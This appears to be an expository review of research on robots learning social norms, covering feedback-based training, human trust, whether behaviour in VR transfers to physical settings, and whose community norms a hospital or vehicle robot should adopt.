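The simulated robot moved around a 5-by-10 grid of squares in five colours. It had to reach the goal colour and avoid prohibited colours, which stood for rooms it should not enter. At first it did not know the reward for any colour. It kept an estimate of each reward as a set of weights *w*, which it used to calculate *π*(*a* | *s*; *w*), the probability of taking action *a* in square *s*.

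When the teacher named an action, the robot stored it. It then adjusted the weights to increase

*L*(*w*) = product of *π*(*a* | *s*; *w*) over all the recommended actions.

If the teacher had recommended going left in one square and up in another, and the robot gave these actions probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, their product would be 0.2. Changing the weights to make the probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 would raise the product to 0.72. Each weight applies to a colour rather than a single square, so a lesson about one blue square could affect how the robot behaves around other blue squares.

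When the teacher gave a score *f* instead, the robot adjusted the weights to reduce

loss = −*f* × log *π*(*a* | *s*; *w*).

A positive score makes the action more likely and a negative score makes it less likely. A score of +2 pushes the probability up twice as hard as +1. A teacher can therefore show how bad a mistake was, which they couldn't do by naming the right action.

The results depended on what the simulated teacher's scores measured. Some teachers scored an action by its long-term consequences, given how the robot currently behaved. When they taught a robot that also gave weight to distant rewards, it usually reached the goal but entered many prohibited rooms. A robot that gave distant rewards little weight entered few prohibited rooms but hardly ever reached the goal. This weight is set by a number called the discount factor. With a factor of 0.9, a reward five moves away keeps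 about 59% of its value, while with a factor of 0.1 it keeps 0.001%.

Another simulated teacher worked better. It judged only the latest action, assumed that the robot would behave perfectly afterwards, and added a penalty if the action broke a rule. With this teacher, far-sighted robots learned to reach the goal with few violations. This suggests that a robot needs to know whether "bad" refers to its latest action or to where its whole plan is heading. The robots in these simulations treated scores as comments on their latest action, so they misunderstood teachers who meant something else.

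Hsiung and colleagues mixed this second kind of scoring with instructions. More instruction tended to reduce violations, while more scoring tended to help the robot reach its goal. The researchers thought 70% instruction and 30% scoring was the best compromise, though the proportions made only a modest difference. The simulated teachers switched between the two at random, so teachers who know a ward well might choose better moments for each.

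The group reported a further improvement in *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* (2022), where teachers could tell the robot which rooms were acceptable instead of judging how it crossed them. The robot learned faster and performed better. The change makes sense because people normally express norms at this level, as when a nurse says "stay out of the operating theatre".

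These simulations do not test the norm base that Malle and colleagues had proposed two years earlier. That design weighed efficiency and norms on a single scale of deontic force, while the 2022 algorithms represent a context's norms as a reward function. A low reward can keep a robot out of a prohibited room, but the robot can't tell from the reward whether people forbid entry or the room is just a poor route. It might therefore learn to avoid the operating theatre without being able to explain why to a colleague.

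### How people choose to teach

In *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching* (2023), Vivienne Bihe Chi and Bertram Malle had people train a simulated robot to behave appropriately in a healthcare setting. Each time the robot proposed an action, the teacher could instruct it or evaluate its proposal, and 89.5% of teachers used both methods. Which method they chose depended on how difficult the task was, what the robot had just done and how much it had learned.

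Most teachers would find it unnatural to teach a robot that accepts only demonstrations or only ratings. But many learning programs allow only one kind of feedback or treat variation in feedback as noise. According to *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics* (2024), recent work suggests that this may discard useful information and make the robot learn less well.

Whether a teacher instructs or evaluates the robot could help it work out which of the three errors the teacher is trying to fix. If teachers explain what to do when they think the robot doesn't know, an instruction might mean that the robot lacks a norm, while a low score might mean that it knows the norm but has misjudged its importance. Researchers should test this interpretation before any robot relies on it.

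Chi and Malle (2023), in *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies*, reported that people's choice of teaching method was affected by their emerging trust in the robot, its recent performance and its overall progress. This makes teaching harder to model than if people always used 70% instruction and 30% evaluation. Two nurses might respond differently to the same mistake if one had seen the robot do well all morning and the other had just watched it fail.

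### How trust changes during teaching

A robot that makes mistakes as it learns can make its teachers distrust it, and teachers who lose trust may give up. In *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners*, Chi and Malle (2024) tested whether teaching protects against this loss. They randomly assigned participants either to teach a virtual healthcare robot interactively or to supervise it. Over 15 trials, the robot went from making many mistakes to behaving almost flawlessly, and participants reported how their trust changed.

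Interactive teachers recovered better from their initial loss of trust in the robot than supervisors did. They also became more willing to trust it with additional tasks, even if it had learned slowly. This is encouraging for the norm-learning game, which depends on people continuing to correct a robot that behaves impolitely at first.

In this experiment, interactive teachers were more likely than supervisors to credit the robot's improvement to their own training, even though the researchers controlled its behaviour. Teaching can apparently make people feel responsible for progress they did not cause. By the end, the robot behaved well on the tasks it had practised, so it was reasonable to trust it with those. But nothing in its training established that it would know the norms for new tasks, so the teachers' greater confidence in how it would handle them could have been misplaced.

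A hospital should therefore not rely only on a robot's teachers to decide when the robot is ready to leave the virtual ward. People who have spent hours correcting a robot know its weaknesses, but they may overestimate what they have taught it. Staff who have not trained the robot could test it in rooms it has not seen, including some where it should ignore the rule it has practised most.

Chi and Malle describe their robot as simulated or virtual, but this does not mean that participants wore headsets. The robot also improved on a fixed schedule, so the experiment provides little evidence about trust in a robot that learns something and then forgets it. In *Human Perceptions of Task Load and Trust*, Ayub, De Francesco and colleagues had people teach and test a physical robot that learned to recognise objects over several sessions. In an experiment with a similar design, 60 people each taught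 a robot five times. Their trust fell significantly over the sessions if the robot forgot objects it had learned, although they did not find the teaching more demanding.

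## What carries over from virtual scenes to physical ones

A robot that behaves well in a virtual hospital ward may still behave badly in a real one. The people whose behaviour it learned from may act differently outside VR, and its teachers may have tolerated behaviour from a virtual robot that they would not accept from a physical one. The robot may also fail to recognise a real room as the kind of place it learned about. Solving one of these problems does not solve the others. For example, even if patients kept the same distance from a real robot as from a virtual one, the real robot might still fail to notice that a patient was asleep.

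### Whether people act in VR as they would outside it

The virtual version of Milgram's obedience experiment is a demanding test of how seriously people take a virtual scene, because every participant knew that the victim did not exist. Slater and colleagues ran it in a CAVE, where each participant sat at a desk with a shock machine, beside a human experimenter. Through a window they saw a virtual woman, called the Learner, who had supposedly memorised pairs of words. Whenever she answered wrongly or not at all, the participant had to raise the voltage and press a button to shock her, up to 20 times in a full session. The Learner complained more and more, demanded to stop, then slumped forward and went silent.

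For 11 of the 34 participants, the researchers covered the window after a brief introduction. These participants read the Learner's answers as text, and she did not protest.

| | Saw and heard the Learner (23 people) | Text only (11 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave all 20 shocks | 17 | 11 |
| Stopped early or wanted to | 12 | 1 |
| Median wait before the 19th shock | 23 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Average heart rate early in the questions | 74 | 82 |
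| Average heart rate late in the questions | 78 | 79 |

The most revealing result is the wait before the 19th shock, after the Learner had stared at the participant without answering. Participants had been told to count silence as a wrong answer, so they had no practical reason to wait, but eight of those who could see the Learner repeated the question. Two people also admitted that they had tried to help her by stressing the correct answers as they read out the choices. Slater and colleagues argue that this makes the experience different from watching a distressing film, because film viewers do not expect to change what happens.

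The two groups differed in several ways at once, since only one saw the Learner, heard her voice and received protests. The researchers acknowledge they do not know whether written protests would have had the same effect. They also excluded a participant who stopped after five shocks, which makes early withdrawal look rarer than it was.

About 74% of the people who saw the Learner gave every shock, and 65% of participants in one of Milgram's conditions continued to the maximum voltage. These similar figures do not show that people obey equally in VR, because the experiments differed. Milgram's participants believed they were hurting someone. The virtual Learner protested less violently than Milgram's actor, and the experimenter reminded hesitant participants that they could stop whenever they wanted. A person may press the last button out of obedience or because the shock is fake, and both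 would look the same in a recording. Some participants said they could continue only by reassuring themselves that nothing was really happening. A designer who used the number of refusals to estimate the strength of the norm against hurting people would therefore probably underestimate it.

Pressing a button is also an abstract way to hurt someone. In *Simulating Moral Actions*, Francis, Terbeck and colleagues (2017) tried to make the harmful act more realistic. In their first experiment, 40 people read the footbridge dilemma and 14 other dilemmas that involved harming someone with their own strength. Half answered questions on a computer, while the other half held the handle of a robotic arm, which they pushed forward to carry out the act or pulled back to refuse. When they pushed, the arm resisted as if the handle had met something soft.

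People with the robotic arm carried out the harmful act in 54% of the dilemmas. Those at the computer judged it acceptable in 33% and said they would do it in 41%. The difference between 54% and 41% was borderline significant (p = 0.055), so the experiment is better evidence of a gap between action and approval than between action and prediction. People who scored higher on callousness also tended to push harder, so a designer who took a forceful push as a sign of moral conviction could be measuring callousness instead, though only 20 people used the arm.

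In the second experiment, 25 visitors to a public event put on a headset and stood behind a large virtual man on a footbridge. When they reached out, they touched a sculpture of a person's back, made of foam and silicone and warmed by wires. The sculpture resisted a tentative push, but a harder one tipped it over, and the virtual man fell off the bridge.

Of these 25 people, 56% pushed him. In an earlier experiment by the same group, 63.3% of 30 people used a joystick to push the man, while 10% of another 30, who read the dilemma, said they would push him.

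The gap between 10% and 56% is very large, but it is between what people said on paper and what they did in a simulation, and neither group faced a real person. Perhaps people who read the dilemma underestimate what they would do, or perhaps people in headsets do things they would never do on a real bridge. Francis and colleagues doubt that VR simply makes people readier to act, because in another experiment people were less willing to risk their own lives in VR than on paper. That is a reasonable reply to one objection, but it does not show that people who push in VR would also push in real life, and the researchers write that they did not aim to predict real-life behaviour.

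### Whether virtual people can make participants behave

People follow some norms partly because others are watching. Lee, Sul and Kim (2018) found that people gave more deontological answers to moral dilemmas when a human observer was present, apparently out of concern for their reputation. *You can't judge me!* (Sterna, Pilarczyk and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a virtual observer would have the same effect.

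The researchers analysed data from 57 people who read dilemmas in a headset. A realistic virtual man stood in view and kept looking at the participant for half of the session, and was absent for the other half. His presence raised participants' skin conductance but made no significant difference to their judgments (p = 0.76). The researchers calculated that their experiment could have detected an effect as large as the one Lee and colleagues had reported, so a small sample is unlikely to explain the lack of a significant difference. They did not test a human observer themselves, so the comparison with Lee and colleagues' experiment is indirect.

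Sterna and colleagues also cite an experiment by Mol, van der Heijden and Potters (2020), in which a virtual observer did not significantly change how much people cheated in an economic game. If virtual onlookers generally don't make people worry about their reputation, VR recordings will understate the norms that depend on that worry. For example, someone might push through a queue of virtual commuters because they don't feel the shame that would stop them in a real queue.

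This may not apply equally to all norms. Sterna and colleagues discuss a theory by Swinth and Blascovich (2002), who distinguish automatic reactions from deliberate choices. According to the theory, a virtual person only has to seem present to affect an automatic reaction, but must also seem able to interact to affect a deliberate choice. If so, how people keep personal space in VR might match their behavior outside it more closely than how honest they are. The theory also suggests an easy follow-up study in which the observer talks to participants before the dilemmas begin.

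*Effect of Social Settings on Proxemics During Social Interactions* (2020) provides some direct evidence about personal space. Participants experienced a breach of personal-space norms at a train station and in a zone for sports fans, in both real and virtual conditions. The researchers concluded that social norms still exist in VR, but they found no main effect of the setting on how sensitive participants were to the breach. The results therefore don't give a robot the rule it would need about whether fans in a crowd tolerate more contact than commuters do.

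### Why arousal does not prove matching conduct

A rise in heart rate or skin conductance is evidence that a scene has affected someone. This is useful because a participant who feels nothing is probably not treating the virtual people as people. But the body could react in the same way before very different actions, such as refusing an order and reluctantly obeying it. In the virtual Milgram experiment, average heart rate rose by about four beats a minute among participants who saw the Learner, and most of them still gave every shock.

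The virtual observer raised participants' arousal, measured by skin conductance, as a human observer does. Unlike a human observer, however, he did not change their judgments. From skin conductance alone, he would have seemed a good substitute for a real person.

Arousal can still be related to moral judgment. In the same experiment, people who reacted more strongly to the question in a personal dilemma, such as whether to push a stranger onto the tracks, were more likely to give the utilitarian answer. That reaction was brief, whereas the observer raised arousal generally, so researchers who record both need to report them separately.

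To show that people behave the same way in virtual and physical scenes, researchers have to compare their behaviour in both. They can do this for personal space but not for electric shocks. VR makes the Milgram experiment acceptable because participants know the shocks are unreal, but that knowledge also makes it hard to tell what they would do if the shocks were real. Slater and colleagues recognise that more realistic technology would not solve this problem, because the ethical objection would return if participants could no longer tell the virtual Learner from a real woman.

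### Whether people respond to a virtual robot as to a physical one

Robots are easier to compare, since an experimenter can put a physical robot in a room and copy both into VR. Plomin, Schweidler and Oehme (2023), in *Virtual reality check*, did this with Temi, a wheeled robot with a touchscreen and no arms. Temi guided people round a small gallery of five paintings and described each one until they chose to move on. Ten people took the tour with the physical robot, ten in a VR headset, and ten on an ordinary screen with a gamepad.

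The questionnaires showed no statistically significant difference in trust or engagement. Average engagement was 5.20 out of 7 with the physical robot, 5.21 in VR and 4.56 on the screen. People also listened to the robot for similar lengths of time.

The researchers also measured trust by recording how close people stayed to the robot. While following it to the first painting, people kept an average of 0.74 metres away in the real gallery, 0.98 in VR and 1.98 on the screen. The large distance on the screen probably had little to do with trust. Some people struggled with the gamepad, and two said they stood back to see both the painting and the robot. By the fifth painting, the three groups kept similar distances.

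Sadka, Zuckerman and colleagues (2020), in *Virtual-reality as a Simulation Tool for Non-humanoid Social Robots*, studied a much less human machine, a small ball that rolls over a dome. People tend to see the ball rolling towards them as a greeting, and the ball rolling out of sight behind the dome as avoidance. The researchers showed both movements to 38 students, some using the physical robot and others using a virtual copy in a matching virtual room. The two groups interpreted the movements similarly.

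This is encouraging for researchers who want to test a robot's gestures before building it. But the students only had to distinguish approach from avoidance, so the experiment gives less reason to think VR would preserve finer distinctions, such as whether a robot approached a patient gently or too abruptly.

### Why finding no difference does not establish equivalence

A statistical test can fail to find a difference because none exists or because the experiment was too small. Plomin and colleagues report that their test of trust had a power of only 15.5%, so if the true differences were as large as the ones they observed, the test would detect them in only about one experiment in six.

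Their distance data show how much people's distance from the virtual and physical robots could still differ. A 95% confidence interval is, roughly, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. In this table, a positive number means people stayed further from the virtual robot than from the physical one.

| Point in the tour | Average difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
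| Walking to the first painting | 24 cm | −1 to 48 cm |
| First painting | 11 cm | −5 to 28 cm |
| Second painting | −8 cm | −27 to 12 cm |
| Third painting | 6 cm | −9 to 21 cm |
| Fourth painting | 5 cm | −12 to 22 cm |
| Fifth painting | 1 cm | −22 to 24 cm |

At the fifth painting, the averages were almost identical, but the true difference could still have been more than 20 centimetres in either direction. To argue that the two settings are equivalent, researchers would have to decide how large a difference they could ignore, then show that the whole range of plausible differences lies within that limit. The last three paintings would meet a limit of 25 centimetres, but no painting would meet a limit of 10.

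A limit of 25 centimetres would be too loose for many purposes, because the Japanese and Italian averages in the virtual café differed by only about 30 centimetres. A stricter limit requires many more participants, since the width of the interval shrinks only with the square root of their number. Narrowing the interval at the fifth painting from about 23 centimetres either way to 10 would have required more than 50 people in each setting instead of ten.

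Plomin and colleagues hoped to find no difference between the real and virtual robots, so they used a looser threshold for that comparison (p = 0.20), which makes a difference easier to find. The differences in distance at the paintings did not meet this threshold, but the difference on the way to the first painting did (p = 0.057). By the researchers' own standard, people at first kept further from the virtual robot.

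Sadka and colleagues tested whether VR changed how differently people rated the two gestures. They used Bayes factors, which can provide evidence that an effect is absent. The factors ranged from 0.27 to 0.69, so the data were 1.4 to 3.7 times more probable if VR made no such difference. Researchers often require a ratio of at least three to call evidence substantial, and only one of the four ratings reached it. The results slightly favour similarity, but less strongly than the paper's conclusion suggests.

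### Distances to real and virtual robots

Li, van Almkerk and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing Human-Robot Proxemics between Virtual Reality and the Real World*, reported that people preferred to be closer to a physical robot than to a virtual one. People also found the virtual robot more discomforting, which the researchers think could explain the difference in distance. Sadka and colleagues cite this experiment but reverse its result. In an earlier thesis with the same title, Li (2018) identified the robot as Pepper and recommended that researchers compare how people perceive the virtual and physical robots before using VR for an experiment.

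Discomfort cannot fully explain why people keep a greater distance from a virtual robot than from a physical one. In *Assessing perceived discomfort and proxemic behavior*, a humanoid service robot approached 32 people, once physically and three times in augmented reality. The participants kept a greater distance from the life-sized augmented-reality version than from the physical robot, but did not find it more uncomfortable.

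The way people see distance in VR may affect how far away they want a robot to stop. Grzeskowiak, Babel and colleagues (2020) note in *Toward Virtual Reality-based Evaluation of Robot Navigation among People* that objects in VR seem closer than they are. If a headset made every distance look 20% shorter, a person who wanted a robot to stop one metre away would stop it at 1.25 metres. A designer could correct for a bias like this if it were always the same size.

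Grzeskowiak and colleagues found a difference in the opposite direction. They asked people to stay 1.5 metres from Pepper as it rolled slowly back and forth. On average, people kept 1.39 metres from the physical robot but only 1.03 metres from the virtual one, perhaps because they were less afraid of a collision in VR. The researchers had usable data from only five people. Some of the gap may also be measurement error, because they used different equipment in the two settings and, in VR, relied partly on Pepper's own motion sensors, which overestimated its speed.

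The tasks also differed, since Li's participants chose a comfortable distance, while Grzeskowiak and colleagues gave theirs a distance to maintain. Until researchers know which differences come from the headset and which from the task, a robot should not simply apply a distance recorded in VR to a real corridor.

Other research has done little to establish whether results from virtual scenes carry over to physical ones. In their February 2026 review of 33 studies of social robots, Helgert and colleagues found that 29 took place in laboratories. The other four were field studies, all using augmented reality. In eight studies, the researchers raised doubts about ecological validity. In eight, including five of the same ones, they called for comparisons of virtual and physical results. At least 616 of the roughly 1,080 participants were university students, and only 42 were older adults, who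 make up a large share of the patients a hospital robot would encounter. The review covers articles published up to April 2025, so it may have missed more recent comparisons.

### Whether a robot taught in simulation would behave properly in a real room

Even if people reacted identically to virtual and physical robots, a physical robot could misperceive its surroundings in ways a virtual one might not. The software that renders a virtual scene already stores what each object is and where it is. A robot that receives this information directly never mistakes a sleeping patient for a pile of blankets, so its teachers never see how it behaves after such a mistake.

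Suppose a robot on a ward has learned its norms perfectly but has to recognise that it is making a delivery, that the patient is awake, and that she has asked a question. If it gets these right 95%, 95% and 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will get all three right only about 81% of the time. In nearly one in five deliveries, it may follow a norm meant for a different situation, which would look like bad manners to the patient.

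Programmers can make virtual sensing more realistic, but it takes a lot of work. Grzeskowiak and colleagues put a real Pepper robot and a real person in separate areas and represented both in one virtual scene. They simulated Pepper's ultrasound, infrared, laser and depth sensors, with settings for random noise, false peaks and surfaces that a sensor misses at a steep angle. They could not switch off the real sensors through Pepper's software, so they overwrote the readings in its memory. This work helped Pepper detect that something was in front of it, but a norm may depend on subtler facts, such as whether a visitor is crying.

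Slow reactions can also turn good behaviour into bad. In that experiment, the virtual scene updated about 21 times a second, and the researchers suspected that network delays slowed the robot's reactions. At Pepper's top speed in the experiment, 0.35 metres per second, a robot that takes half a second to respond to "wait" will roll another 17 centimetres, which may take it through the door. A robot that has learned to announce itself before entering would then announce itself while entering. This problem could not arise in the text version of the norm-learning game, because typed actions take no time.

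A real ward will also contain things missing from the virtual one, such as a walking frame across the doorway or a cake on the medication trolley. A robot with no entry for an object may treat it as irrelevant. Even in tidy scenes, the planners tested in NormAct followed unstated norms in only about a quarter of trials. Sound is another difference. A virtual robot can obey "be quiet" simply because its programmers gave it no sound, but a real robot's motors make noise. While they were in VR, some of Grzeskowiak's participants could still hear the real Pepper moving around in its own area, and they timed their steps by the sound.

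None of the studies described so far taught a robot a norm in a virtual scene and then measured whether it followed that norm in a physical room. Mars Escape came fairly close, using recordings from an online game to control a physical robot in a museum, but the visitors' survey did not test the robot's norms. Tomic's simulated robots transferred their shopping skills only to another simulation. Grzeskowiak and colleagues hope their platform will help with the move from virtual to physical scenes, since it lets a real robot use its own motors and software near a virtual copy of a person, without risk of a collision. This could expose timing and movement problems, but a robot with simulated sensors would still need a separate test of what it recognises.

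To test directly what carries over, researchers could have the robot make the same deliveries in a virtual ward and a physical copy of that ward, and ask staff who had not trained it to judge its conduct. If it broke a norm only in the physical ward, the researchers could repeat the delivery and tell it the context. If it then behaved properly, it had probably misread the situation. If it still broke the norm, the cause might be a delay, a movement error or a norm it had learned too narrowly.

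If a robot broke no norms in 30 deliveries, its true rate of violations could still be almost 10%. It would take about 300 deliveries without a violation to be reasonably confident that the rate was below 1%.

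## Whose norms the robot learns and whether it should follow them

A robot could complete 300 deliveries without breaking a norm and still be following norms it should never have learned. Researchers who want to train machines on people's behaviour or judgments often move quickly from one to the other. Autonomous Vehicle International quotes Cecchini, whose group studies judgments of ordinary driving, as saying that its ratings will provide "robust data on what we consider moral behavior" for developing algorithms. To get from a recording in VR to a rule for a robot, a designer has to accept five claims:

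1. The participants behaved or judged in a certain way in a virtual scene.
2. The wider community behaves or judges in the same way.
3. Its members approve of this and expect it of each other.
4. The resulting norm is a good one.
5. A robot should follow it too.

The recording is direct evidence only for the first claim. Suppose participants in a virtual hospital stay silent when a senior doctor names the wrong dose. Even if real junior staff do the same, and resent colleagues who speak up, a robot should not learn to keep quiet.

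Two philosophers argue that robotics researchers too readily treat norms as a guide to good behaviour. They list seven problems. A robot's norms may favour one group, be imposed on people for their own good, or reflect only the majority's wishes. People may follow a norm out of habit, or follow one that most of them privately dislike. Norms also go out of date, and robots may themselves change them for the worse.

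### Whether the participants represent the community

Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues (2019), in *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, asked 184 people in headsets which of two actions was more acceptable when a car could not avoid a crash. They recruited these participants through social media, university mailing lists and personal contacts, and required native-level German. Another 368 people, from 24 countries, judged simplified animations online, but their median age group was 18 to 29.

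The researchers also excluded people from the headset experiment if they had experienced car-related trauma or were prone to motion sickness or epileptic seizures. This was a sensible precaution, but a car trained on this data would learn nothing from crash survivors, who know better than most how much harm a car's choice can do.

More varied samples are possible. Future Transport-News' *Loughborough University conducts research on passenger responses in emergency situations* describes a VR study of 91 people, including children aged 8 to 17 and adults with characteristics protected by British equality law, such as a disability. They sat together as avatars in a self-driving taxi during a flood, a fire or a collision. According to ITS UK's *Researchers use virtual reality to understand how people respond*, the aim is to help the British government understand how such taxis should be designed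 for passengers with different needs. The study measured people's responses and did not train a taxi, but a sample like this would be a better source of norms than one recruited through a university mailing list.

The mix of participants affects the norm base when groups disagree. *Autonomy bias*, a study of pedestrians and self-driving vehicles, notes that people's views of these vehicles sometimes vary systematically with age and gender. Suppose that 90% of students but only 40% of older patients think a robot may enter a room as soon as it has knocked. In a sample of 95 students and five older patients, 87.5% would accept the rule. On a ward where 70% of the people are older patients and the rest share the students' view, only 55% would. A statistician could give the patients' answers more weight, but the estimate for older patients would still be based on five people, two of whom accepted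 the rule.

Participants' judgments can depend on their position in the scene as well as their background. Kallioinen and colleagues showed the same crashes to passengers, pedestrians and uninvolved observers. In one scene, the car could hit two pedestrians or drive off a cliff with its two occupants. The odds of preferring the cliff were about 5.3 times as high for observers as for passengers, and about 3.6 times as high for pedestrians as for passengers. If 30% of passengers preferred the cliff, for example, about 69% of observers and 61% of pedestrians would. Researchers who put every participant in the driver's seat would therefore miss a disagreement between people inside and outside the car.

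Observers have nothing to lose, which is a reason to let them decide. But they were among the least confident in their answers when the choice was between a group of adults and a smaller group that included children, so their impartiality may not give them a clear view.

### Norms from more than one culture

Japanese participants in the virtual café experiment kept a greater distance from a virtual agent than Italian participants did, which is some direct evidence of cultural variation. Evidence on moral choices comes mostly from surveys. Complexity Digest's *Self-driving car dilemmas reveal that moral choices are not universal* (2018) summarises a survey of 2.3 million people around the world, which suggested that it would be hard to agree on a universal moral code for self-driving cars. The online experiment by Kallioinen and colleagues had participants from many countries, but its statistical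 models accounted only for age and gender, not country.

VR is well suited to such comparisons because researchers can run the same scene in Rome and Osaka, but it may not mean the same thing in both places. Dutch people commonly greet friends of a different gender with three kisses on alternate cheeks, while British people tend to shake hands. If a virtual character holds out its hand, a researcher can measure how quickly people take it but may never discover that some would have preferred another greeting.

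A designer can also mistake a local custom for a general one. Suppose a company in western Europe asks its staff how a robot receptionist should behave, and they agree, perhaps thinking of scarves and sunglasses, that visitors should uncover their faces indoors. The robot then politely asks a Muslim woman to remove her face veil. This can happen without any hostility to Muslims among the staff, because people who all share a custom may not notice that it is one.

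Storing a separate norm base for each country would not solve this problem, since the visitor and the staff may live in the same town. A robot cannot safely guess a stranger's community from her clothes or apparent race. It could instead greet visitors in a way most of them accept, such as saying hello from well outside arm's reach, and let each person come closer.

### Whether people approve of what they do

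People sometimes follow a norm because each of them wrongly believes that the others support it. Social scientists call this pluralistic ignorance. The psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that many college students disliked heavy drinking but thought they were unusual, and joined in to avoid alienating their friends. Research from the 1970s found that white Americans similarly overestimated how many other white people supported strict racial segregation.

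Heavy drinking on that campus might well count as a norm under Malle and his co-authors' definition, because students both did it and seemed to expect it of each other. A robot that learned from their behaviour would pick up a practice that most of them might have been glad to give up. By acting on it, the robot would also seem to confirm that everyone approved.

Researchers can check whether a practice depends on people misjudging each other's views by privately asking them whether they approve of it and how many others they think approve. If 30% approve but on average people guess that 80% do, the practice probably depends on that misunderstanding. VR might also help if people worry less about their reputation in front of virtual onlookers than human ones, because their behaviour in a headset might then be closer to their private views. This needs testing, because some people would probably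 follow the norm out of habit even when alone.

People's habits can conflict with their values. A company's staff may sincerely want to treat male and female managers equally and still listen more carefully to men. If asked to choose a voice for a robot that gives instructions, they might choose a male one without noticing the conflict. A headset recording of whom they looked at and obeyed would capture the habit accurately, but the robot's designer would need to ask about their values to learn that they wanted to change it.

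What people endorse can also depend on how they are asked. Kallioinen and colleagues cite an experiment in which people programming a self-driving car were more willing to endanger its occupants to save pedestrians than people driving in a simulator. They also cite earlier research in which people approved of cars that would sacrifice their occupants to save more lives, but preferred to buy cars that would protect them. Choices made while programming may be the better guide to what people want from a machine, because programming is closer to a designer's work and leaves more time for thought. But the buyers' preference is also sincere, and cars designed to put pedestrians first can't protect them if nobody buys those cars.

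A designer should also record how sure people are, because a norm base that stored only the majority's answer would overstate their certainty. In the headset experiment, the model estimated a 71% chance that a participant would find it more acceptable to endanger the larger group of adults than the group with children, but average confidence was only about 50 on a scale from 0 to 100.

### Whether a common norm is a good one

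A norm can be unjust even when a community agrees on it, follows it and sincerely approves of it. Racial segregation had wide support in parts of the United States, and a robot that learned the norms of those communities would have helped to enforce it. The definition of a norm doesn't exclude unjust ones, so Keeling's objection to basing a car's decisions on drivers' choices also applies to norms.

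Majorities also cause difficulties over less serious matters. Suppose 60% of patients think a robot should wake them for a routine check and give this a deontic force of +0.8, while 40% object and give it −0.6. The average is

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × (−0.6) = +0.24.

The robot would store waking patients as a mild prescription, a view that none of the patients hold. If it followed the majority instead, it would annoy 40% of them every night. For a decision like this, which mainly affects one person, the robot should ask each patient in the evening and treat the answer as that patient's preference, rather than use either figure.

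Critics also worry about paternalism, which means overriding people's choices for their own good. They imagine a robot that ignores any command containing a swear word. Its designers would be imposing a norm against swearing on users, although swearing at a robot harms nobody. Designers could avoid much of this problem by separating the norms a robot follows from those it enforces. A hospital robot can speak politely without demanding politeness from a patient in pain. The separation is harder to maintain when the robot has authority, such as when it stands in for a doctor and tells a patient to lose weight.

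The best reply to these objections is that a robot with no learned norms would not be neutral, because its programmers' habits would determine how close it stands to people and whether it knocks. Norms collected from a community and stored where people can read them are at least easier to challenge. The two philosophers do not want researchers to abandon norm-following robots. They recommend involving users in the design, discussing which norms people really endorse, and deliberately including marginalised groups.

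Community feedback of this kind helps most when people don't know what others in their group want. For example, students who discover in a discussion that few of them enjoy heavy drinking can tell the designers to leave it out. Feedback helps much less when a majority knowingly wants something unfair, because more feedback will only reinforce the unfair norm in the robot.

Designers therefore need some limits that feedback cannot change. Kallioinen and colleagues discuss one example, the guidelines drawn up by an ethics commission of the German transport ministry. These prohibit any distinction by age, gender or physical or mental condition in an unavoidable crash. They also prohibit people involved in creating the risks of traffic from sacrificing people who are not.

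The guidelines conflict with several judgments in the headset experiment, so a car that followed the guidelines would have to ignore what many participants wanted. Participants tended to protect the group with children even when this endangered more adults, which is hard to reconcile with a ban on distinctions by age. The model also estimated an 84% chance that they would rather endanger a small group on the pavement than a larger group on the road, though people on a pavement seem less involved in the traffic. Preferences were almost evenly divided between endangering pedestrians and sending the car's occupants over the cliff, while the guidelines appear to favour the pedestrians.

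The conflict between the guidelines and the majority's views is no reason to drop the guidelines, since a limit that never contradicted the majority would be pointless. But it does matter who sets them. If engineers wrote the limits privately, they would bring back the paternalism that community feedback was supposed to prevent. A public commission can at least publish its reasons and hear objections. It should set only a few limits, since a long list would leave the community little to decide.

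### Norms that change

A norm can also become wrong after the robot learns it. Many Europeans stopped shaking hands within weeks at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, but a greeting robot trained the previous winter would have kept offering its hand.

The obvious reply is to let people's corrections keep changing the norm base, but the designer then has to decide how fast. In a simple version, the robot combines the old force with each new correction:

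new force = (1 − *r*) × old force + *r* × correction

Here *r* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the robot learns from one correction. Suppose "shake hands" has a force of +0.8 and people start correcting it to −0.8. If *r* is 0.1, the force stays positive until the seventh correction, so the robot will offer its hand to several people who do not want it. If *r* is 0.5, one correction brings the force to zero, so a single visitor who dislikes handshakes could cancel the norm for everyone.

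No setting solves the problem completely, because the first people to abandon a norm look like people who are breaking it. When a few office workers stopped wearing suits, an observer could not have known whether they were careless or early in adopting a new norm. A robot could reduce the risk by requiring corrections from several people and asking them whether they object to the norm or are only making an exception. Norms that protect people from serious harm should change more slowly, and only after somebody has reviewed the change.

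Robots may also change the norms they are supposed to follow. Some researchers have reported that regular users of voice assistants start giving other people more direct orders, because the assistants respond best to blunt commands. A polite robot nurse could have subtler effects. Patients would have to remember that it cannot increase their painkillers, and staff might begin to think it acceptable to leave a lonely patient with a machine. A test of whether the robot follows the ward's norms would miss this, because the norms themselves would have changed. Researchers would need to compare how staff treat patients before the robot arrives and some months afterwards.

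### Whether people want robots to follow human norms

Even a good human norm may not suit a robot. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) compared people's judgments of human and robot agents in two online experiments with 316 participants in total. Participants expected the robot, more than the human, to sacrifice one person for the good of many, and blamed it more if it did not. They generally thought it permissible for a human to make the sacrifice, but blamed the human more for making it than for doing nothing.

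If this result holds generally, a robot trained on what people do, or on what they demand of each other, would learn the wrong norm and might hold back where people expected it to act. But the experiments did not use VR. When Kallioinen and colleagues put people in headsets, they found no statistically significant difference between judgments of human and computer drivers in any of the three scenarios. Across their headset and online experiments, they report that people judged the two largely alike, with a somewhat stronger preference for self-driving cars to minimise harm. This matches the direction of the 2015 result but suggests a smaller difference, at least for cars.

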